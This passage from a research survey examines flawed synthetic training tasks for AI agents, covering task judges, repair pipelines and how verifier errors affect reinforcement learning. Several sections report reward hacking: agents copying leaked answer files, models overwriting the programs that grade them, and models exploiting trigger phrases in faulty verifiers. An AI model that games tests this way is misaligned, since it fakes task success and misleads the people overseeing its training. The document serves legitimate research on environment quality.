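SETA uses such attempts to find flaws that its earlier checks missed. A separate model, the trajectory judge, reviews only tasks on which every rollout failed. It receives the instruction, the tests, the agents' terminal logs and a count of how often each test failed, which exposes repeated failures like those on the archive task. The pipeline keeps tasks that the judge labels "too hard" and discards those it labels "design flaw". According to Shen and colleagues, the judge succeeds where self-review failed because it has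 no memory of building the task and has evidence from agents that didn't build it either.

The judge labeled 94 tasks as having design flaws, which Shen and colleagues give as around 2%. That appears to be a percentage of the whole collection, since it has about 4,600 tasks. But the judge reviewed only the tasks that every rollout failed, so the share of flawed tasks among those must be higher. The 2% figure is also not an estimate of how many tasks in the collection have defects, because the judge did not review tasks that at least one rollout passed.

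A judge that reviews only tasks on which every attempt fails will miss any flaw that lets even one attempt pass. Suppose a test requires an unstated key name, and an agent that otherwise solves the task guesses the name with probability $q$. The task reaches the judge only if all five attempts fail, which has probability $(1-q)^5$. The judge therefore receives 77% of such tasks if $q$ is 5%, 33% if it is 20%, and 3% if it is 50%. GRPO would reward lucky guesses on the tasks the judge misses.

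Tests that are too weak are even less likely to reach the judge, because they make tasks easier to pass and total failure rare. Finding them requires examining successful rollouts too, as Reflection does for its terminal tasks.

Attempts that almost pass are another place to look for mismatches between a task's instruction, workspace, solution and tests. Shi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro once on almost all of FACET's 6,078 tasks, which have about 23 tests each. It passed 89.4% of the individual tests but completed only 20.9% of the tasks. Of the failed attempts, 54% failed just one or two tests. After reading some of them, Shi and colleagues conclude that agents often do the main work but miss a small requirement, such as the value of one field.

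Careless omissions may be the usual explanation, but a hidden requirement would produce the same result, as in the archive task, where two tests failed and nearly everything else was correct. A single attempt can't distinguish the two explanations. Several attempts could, because careless omissions should cause different tests to fail, while an unfair test should fail repeatedly. A judge could make this comparison for any task with an unfair test, including tasks that some rollouts pass.

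### Repair, and how it can bend the tests

SETA discards the tasks that its judge finds flawed, although adding four strings to the instruction would have saved the archive task. Other pipelines try to repair what they have. FACET's repair step reads the log of the failed validation, decides which part is at fault and changes only that part:

| What went wrong | What FACET repairs |
|---|---|
| The container doesn't build or start properly | workspace |
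| The reference solution crashes | solution |
| The tests don't load, or an assertion is faulty | verifier |
| The instruction doesn't match the workspace | whichever of the two caused the mismatch |

After each repair, the pipeline validates the whole task again from a clean start. It allows up to three repairs while building the workspace and up to five once the task is complete, then stops. Changing one part at a time preserves work that was already correct. If the pipeline regenerated everything, it could fix a wrong path in the tests but introduce a new one in the solution.

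In FACET's experiment on the order of steps, repair raised the number of valid tasks from 46 to 83. This means that 45% of the finished tasks passed only after a model had edited them in response to a failure. Validation consists mainly of the oracle run and the no-op run, so the edits serve to make the solution and the tests agree, which doesn't guarantee that either is correct.

The log task shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the tests correctly require 17, but `solve.sh` ignores case and reports 20. The oracle run fails with the message `assert 20 == 17`. Three different repairs would make it pass:

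- Correct the script so that it counts only lines with ERROR in capitals. The task is now sound.
- Change the number in the tests to 20. The solution and the tests agree, but both contradict the instruction, and an agent that follows the instruction fails.
- Change the tests to 20 and rewrite the instruction to include lower-case "error". The task is sound again, though it is a different task from the one the pipeline planned.

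The error message doesn't indicate which repair to make, and all three would pass both basic runs. Only the instruction shows that the second repair is wrong. FACET's order of construction increases the risk, because its model already bases the tests on the solution's result.

In RST, Li and colleagues resolve such disagreements with a contract that a model writes for each task. The repair model may change the tests only to make them match the contract. It also may not copy expected values from the failure log into the instruction, because that would fix an unfair test by leaking the answer. Similarly, when an agent repairs a workspace in FACET, it sees the original specification as well as the error, so that it doesn't delete a requirement just to get the container to build.

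These rules are instructions to a model, and validation would not catch a violation, because the oracle solution passes weaker tests more easily. A developer could instead enforce them with a program that saves wrong results the old tests rejected and runs the repaired tests on them. If the repaired tests accept any of these results, someone should review the repair. The near-miss loop in *Beyond Task Completion* is similar, but it generates new near-misses after each repair instead of keeping the old ones.

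A task that has needed several repairs may still contain mistakes. When RST chooses tasks to extend in the next round, it treats one successful repair as acceptable but lowers the score of tasks that needed several. Any mistake in a chosen task could pass to every task built from it, so a doubtful repair is riskier there than in a task that won't be extended.

Anchor's reviewer recommends changes to the shared source files, not to individual tasks. If the margin rule is wrong, a developer corrects it in the specification, and the instruction, stored plan and verifier all change together. Nobody can adjust the tests for a single task without changing its instruction. A developer can still make the tests disagree with the instructions by editing only the verifier's generator, and that change would affect every task that uses it.

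## What defective environments do to training

Let $a$ be the share of wrong rollouts that a verifier rewards and $b$ the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong rollout earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$. Correct work therefore earns more by

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. One that rewards 10% of wrong rollouts and rejects 20% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.7. A verifier that rewards rollouts at random has a $J$ of 0, so its rewards contain no information about correctness. If $J$ is below 0, the verifier rewards wrong rollouts more often than correct ones.

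GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any undeserved reward that all rollouts receive equally. It also divides by the standard deviation, and errors change that as well. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. In a large group, two kinds of error then have very different effects:

| Verifier | $J$ | Share of rewarded rollouts that are correct | Advantage of correct over wrong work |
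|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Rejects 10% of correct rollouts | 0.9 | 100% | 4.34 |
| Rewards 10% of wrong rollouts | 0.9 | 34% | 2.56 |

Both faulty verifiers have a $J$ of 0.9, but the false positives do much more damage because so many rollouts are wrong and could be rewarded. On a task that the model solves 95% of the time, the last two advantages would swap. False positives are therefore the bigger concern on hard tasks.

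The third column matters for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every rollout that passes. With the last verifier, about two-thirds of the training examples for this task would be wrong. A verifier whose only error is rejecting correct work would shrink the training set but add no wrong examples.

### Random errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them on math problems. One of these, *Rate or Fate?* by Rad and colleagues, is a theoretical analysis of random errors. It predicts that when $J$ is positive, a model learns at a speed proportional to $J$, so noise delays the final result without changing it. It also predicts that the model stops learning when $J$ is 0 and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

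Some experiments come close to this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of math questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Their Qwen2.5-7B model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

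Other results don't fit so well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, though $J$ was still 0.4. Rad and colleagues themselves found that the kind of error matters. In code generation at a $J$ of 0.3, models scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, against 20.8 with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model.

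Training setups explain part of the disagreement. Training usually stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning lowers the final score. Many setups also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, the theory predicts a final score that depends on $J$, and longer training may not close the gap.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more compute makes up for noise. The experiments used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math, with controlled amounts of false positives and false negatives and varying numbers of rollouts per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts. This counts against the idea that noise affects only how fast a model learns, although the theory describes training for longer,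 which is different from sampling more rollouts per question.

How the errors are grouped also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the rewards in up to 15% of groups, the best score stayed within 2 points of the error-free run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because in many groups, all the rollouts pass or all fail. If all eight rollouts fail, wrongly passing all of them still leaves every advantage at zero, but wrongly passing one gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65.

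### Errors that repeat across a group

A terminal task's tests usually make the same mistake on every rollout, so average error rates can mislead. For example, the verifiers in two task collections might each reject 10% of correct work. In the first collection, every correct rollout has a 10% chance of rejection, which adds noise to GRPO's comparison of rollouts in every group. In the second, 10% of the tasks have impossible tests, so GRPO gets accurate rewards on the other 90% and learns nothing from the defective ones.

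TMax's `task_000051`, whose tests need a file that the setup never creates, belongs in the second collection and wastes only computing time. The same is true of a task whose test accepts anything, since all eight rollouts pass. Under supervised fine-tuning, the impossible test contributes no examples, but the test that accepts anything lets every failed attempt into the training data.

Defects do more harm when they lead to different rewards within a group. Suppose two of eight agents find a readable answer file and copy it, while the other six do the work honestly and fail. The two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six get about −0.58. The update makes copying more likely, so more agents may copy on the next such task. Once all eight copy, their rewards are equal again, and training on this task does nothing to discourage copying.

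Egashira and colleagues studied this process by adding deliberate flaws to a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted every response containing the word "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. When it accepted every response that began with "Certainly", the model got stuck at 64.3%. A flaw that gave the unearned reward only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much extra reward the triggering word or phrase brought and how often the model produced it before training.

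This suggests that models are most likely to learn shortcuts on tasks they can't yet solve, because legitimate attempts bring little reward there. Gupta and Joshi report supporting evidence from Wu and Tang, who let models overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models learned to cheat most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

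Occasional correct rewards help only a little. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step let a stuck model eventually recover. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger. Mixing a few sound tasks into a flawed collection may give similarly limited protection.

Weak tests don't always lead to cheating. The preregistered study *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a model on short Python problems with incomplete tests. These tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's samples that a stricter set rejected, though only about half of those were wrong on inspection. Training with the incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 training steps.

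A plausible explanation is that each problem's tests had different gaps, so no single habit could exploit them all. Leaked answers in terminal tasks can have more in common. In the video task that Yao and colleagues describe, the answer is in `/app/ground_truth.txt`. In another TMax task, `task_000028`, the agent is meant to find three malicious events by examining a video, a program and recorded network traffic, but all three are listed in `/home/user/ground_truth.json`. A habit of searching for such files would find the answers in both tasks. Answer leaks may therefore do more harm per task than weak tests, which are much more common.

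*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures how often agents cheat in this way. It modifies the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 so that a flag reveals when an agent has accessed a hidden solution or read the tests. It can't detect other shortcuts, so its rates are lower bounds. It also compares how agents behave when they are simply asked not to cheat and when they are given clues about the forbidden behavior.

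False negatives can change a model's behavior too. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The harm is milder in ordinary math training, where checkers reject correct answers because of their format. Xu and colleagues measured a final score of 51.82 with such errors and 54.46 after repairing them.

Cheating can also enter through supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on recorded rollouts, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the fine-tuning, two learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving. So a few false positives in a fine-tuning set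 may do disproportionate harm, at least if the later training environment rewards the same trick.

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use math problems. The best evidence about terminal and web tasks comes from comparing filtered or repaired environments with unfiltered ones.

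### Filtered and random terminal tasks

Yao and colleagues compared two sets of 3,500 TMax tasks for training an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. One set was a random sample. The other, RIVER's, contained only tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean in the audit and had then solved at least once in two attempts. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 78,000 recorded rollouts. The main run then took 400 steps, each with 32 tasks and eight rollouts per task. The table gives scores out of 100, with the spread of the average over three seeds:

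| Training | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Random tasks | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 ± 0.7 |
| RIVER | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 ± 1.2 |

RIVER did better than the random tasks on three of the four benchmarks and by 1.7 points on average. With three seeds and this much spread, the difference could still be partly luck. The random tasks also improved the average score by 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 for RIVER, although the audit found defects in nearly two-thirds of the collection they came from.

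Yao and colleagues argue that verifier quality matters more than the number or variety of environments. The comparison between the two runs supports this only weakly because the runs also differ in other ways.

The first is difficulty. Requiring GPT-5.4 to solve each task probably removed hard tasks as well as faulty ones, and an 8-billion-parameter model would rarely solve the hard ones. About 24% of TMax tasks pass both filters, so the random set would contain roughly 850 tasks that pass, compared with 3,500 in RIVER's set. Even if every verifier in TMax were perfect, the random set would probably waste more rollouts on tasks that are too hard for the model.

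The second is a repetition penalty, which lowers the advantage of any turn whose command and output closely resemble those of an earlier turn. RIVER applies it after GRPO has compared the rewards, so the model can learn to avoid loops even from a group in which every rollout fails. The penalty does not appear in the description of the random run.

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty separately and found that adding it to the ordinary reward noticeably improved the average score. A bonus for checking the work before finishing made agents check more often but did not raise their scores. If the random run had no penalty, the two filters together account for less than the full 1.7 points. None of the experiments varies the verifier alone, which would require training on the same tasks with faulty tests and again with repaired ones.

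A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the filters. Yao and colleagues trained four newer Qwen models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using TMax's training method and most of its settings. Training on the filtered tasks produced gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than training on the full collection. However, they took the full collection's scores from the TMax paper rather than rerunning that training, and they ran the containers on their own machines, while TMax used an outside service. The comparison also includes the effect of the difficulty filter.

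Another of their experiments suggests that developers may lose little by discarding doubtful tasks. On about 300 held-out tasks from the filtered collection, the fine-tuned model solved 32.3%. Reinforcement learning on tasks from all eight subject areas raised this to 53.9%, compared with 49.2% when the model trained on only about 800 tasks, all from debugging and systems work. The narrower training also improved the model in subjects it had not practiced, such as data processing. Bad habits learned from defective tasks might spread between subjects just as easily.

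An early experiment by the same group shows that training can appear to succeed while the model gets worse. The group used unfiltered tasks from TermiGen, most of them defective according to the audit. Half the reward was for the share of tests passed and half for passing them all. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from 13,600 rollouts that covered a narrow range of skills. During reinforcement learning, its training reward and its score on held-out tasks of the same kind rose, but its scores on the outside benchmarks fell. Its outputs also became shorter, and Yao and colleagues conclude that it had learned to satisfy a few tests and then stop.

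When they started from the model fine-tuned on 78,000 more varied rollouts, training on the same defective tasks improved the benchmark scores, though it had harmed the other model. They suggest that a model able to do the work has less need of shortcuts, which is consistent with the experiments in which legitimate reward was scarce. The two starting models also differed in the amount of fine-tuning data, so variety may not be the only cause.

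### Impossible tasks on synthetic websites

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied defects in the workspace itself. They had a language model generate 500 websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks. A search found a working sequence of actions for only 48.6% of the tasks. In one example, the agent must buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The price is $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page, the "Add to cart" button adds nothing to the cart, and no button can place the order.

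The pipeline checks each site for broken links, contradictory data and impossible tasks, and repairs what it finds. These repairs raised the share of tasks that an agent could complete to 94.8%. Because the pipeline guides its repairs with the same kind of search used to measure that share, people also replayed some of the tasks, and 91.7% of those worked.

They then trained a small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to choose actions on these sites. The learning curves for sites held out from training were lowest for raw sites with a reward only at the end. Adding rewards for partial progress helped a little. Repaired sites gave better results even with a reward only at the end, and repaired sites with progress rewards gave the best. Removing parts of the full method shows how much each one contributes:

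| Version | Tasks an agent can complete | Database updates that break the site's rules | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 2.8% | 58.7% |
| No check for impossible tasks | 75.6% | 5.2% | 38.5% |
| No check on database updates | 93.9% | 14.3% | 48.1% |
| No progress rewards | 94.8% | 2.8% | 42.6% |

Without the check for impossible tasks, success fell by 20.2 points. The check on database updates also mattered. Without it, nearly all the tasks were still possible, but an agent's actions sometimes changed the wrong data, which made the progress rewards unreliable.

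Zhang and colleagues also put individual defects back into repaired sites and retrained the policy. The most common defects in raw sites, such as placeholder text, had only modest effects. Missing submit buttons and conditions that no action could satisfy caused the largest drops. The number of defects in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm training.

Impossible tasks probably did so much harm here because the policy learned with PPO. Under GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, they would only have wasted time. If PPO's second network predicts that an ordinary checkout will succeed half the time, an impossible checkout earns less than predicted. The update then discourages the agent's actions, including correct ones that it will need on working sites.

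The benefit of repair carried over to benchmarks that the pipeline had not built:

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of synthetic rollouts | 11.9% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, with progress rewards | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

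Reinforcement learning on the raw sites was no better than imitation. Repairing the sites without adding progress rewards added 7.6 points on WebShop and 9.6 on MiniWoB++. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena was within the margin of error. This is stronger evidence for the value of sound environments than RIVER's comparison, because Zhang and colleagues repaired the sites instead of choosing easier tasks. The result may transfer poorly to terminal agents, because they are large language models that can already do much of the work.

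### Gains from imperfect tasks

Training on synthetic tasks can help a great deal even when some are faulty. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 560 SETA tasks, sampled after removing those too hard for the model. Its score rose from 3.1% to 10.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 7.8% to 17.8% on Terminal-Bench 1.0, averaged over eight evaluation runs. The trained model also did better on related programming benchmarks. On CompileBench, which tests whether an agent can build real software, it solved 6 of 15 tasks within four attempts, up from 1.

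In one test task, the model had to install and configure the web server Nginx. The untrained model passed one of eight tests. A version that reasoned at length before acting wrote about 11 times as much and still passed only one. The trained model passed all eight, after responding to errors such as a missing administrator command and a mistake in the configuration file.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained less. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 40% to 43.0%, but the improvement is uncertain because the spread across runs was 2.5 points. Its success rate within five attempts rose from 54% to 58%.

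A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the rewards were accurate. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark's questions. SETA's main result also comes from a Qwen model. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with random rewards or with tasks that had skipped the checks, so their results show that the whole process works but not how much the checks contribute.

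RST is a similar case with a larger model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on their tasks with PPO, which raised its score by 8.24 points on Terminal-Bench 2, 9.33 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 3.97 on Long-Horizon Terminal Bench. The later audit for T1 rejected 39% of the RST tasks it examined. Unless training happened to use mostly sound tasks, the model improved even though many of its training tasks were defective, and cleaner tasks might have produced larger gains.

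Developers can also repair tasks during training. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a system for computer-use agents that uses every rollout both to train the model and to find faults in the application, its tasks or its verifier. After training on twelve of these applications, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.5% to about 67%. That gain reflects both the training and the repairs, so it doesn't show how much the repairs added.
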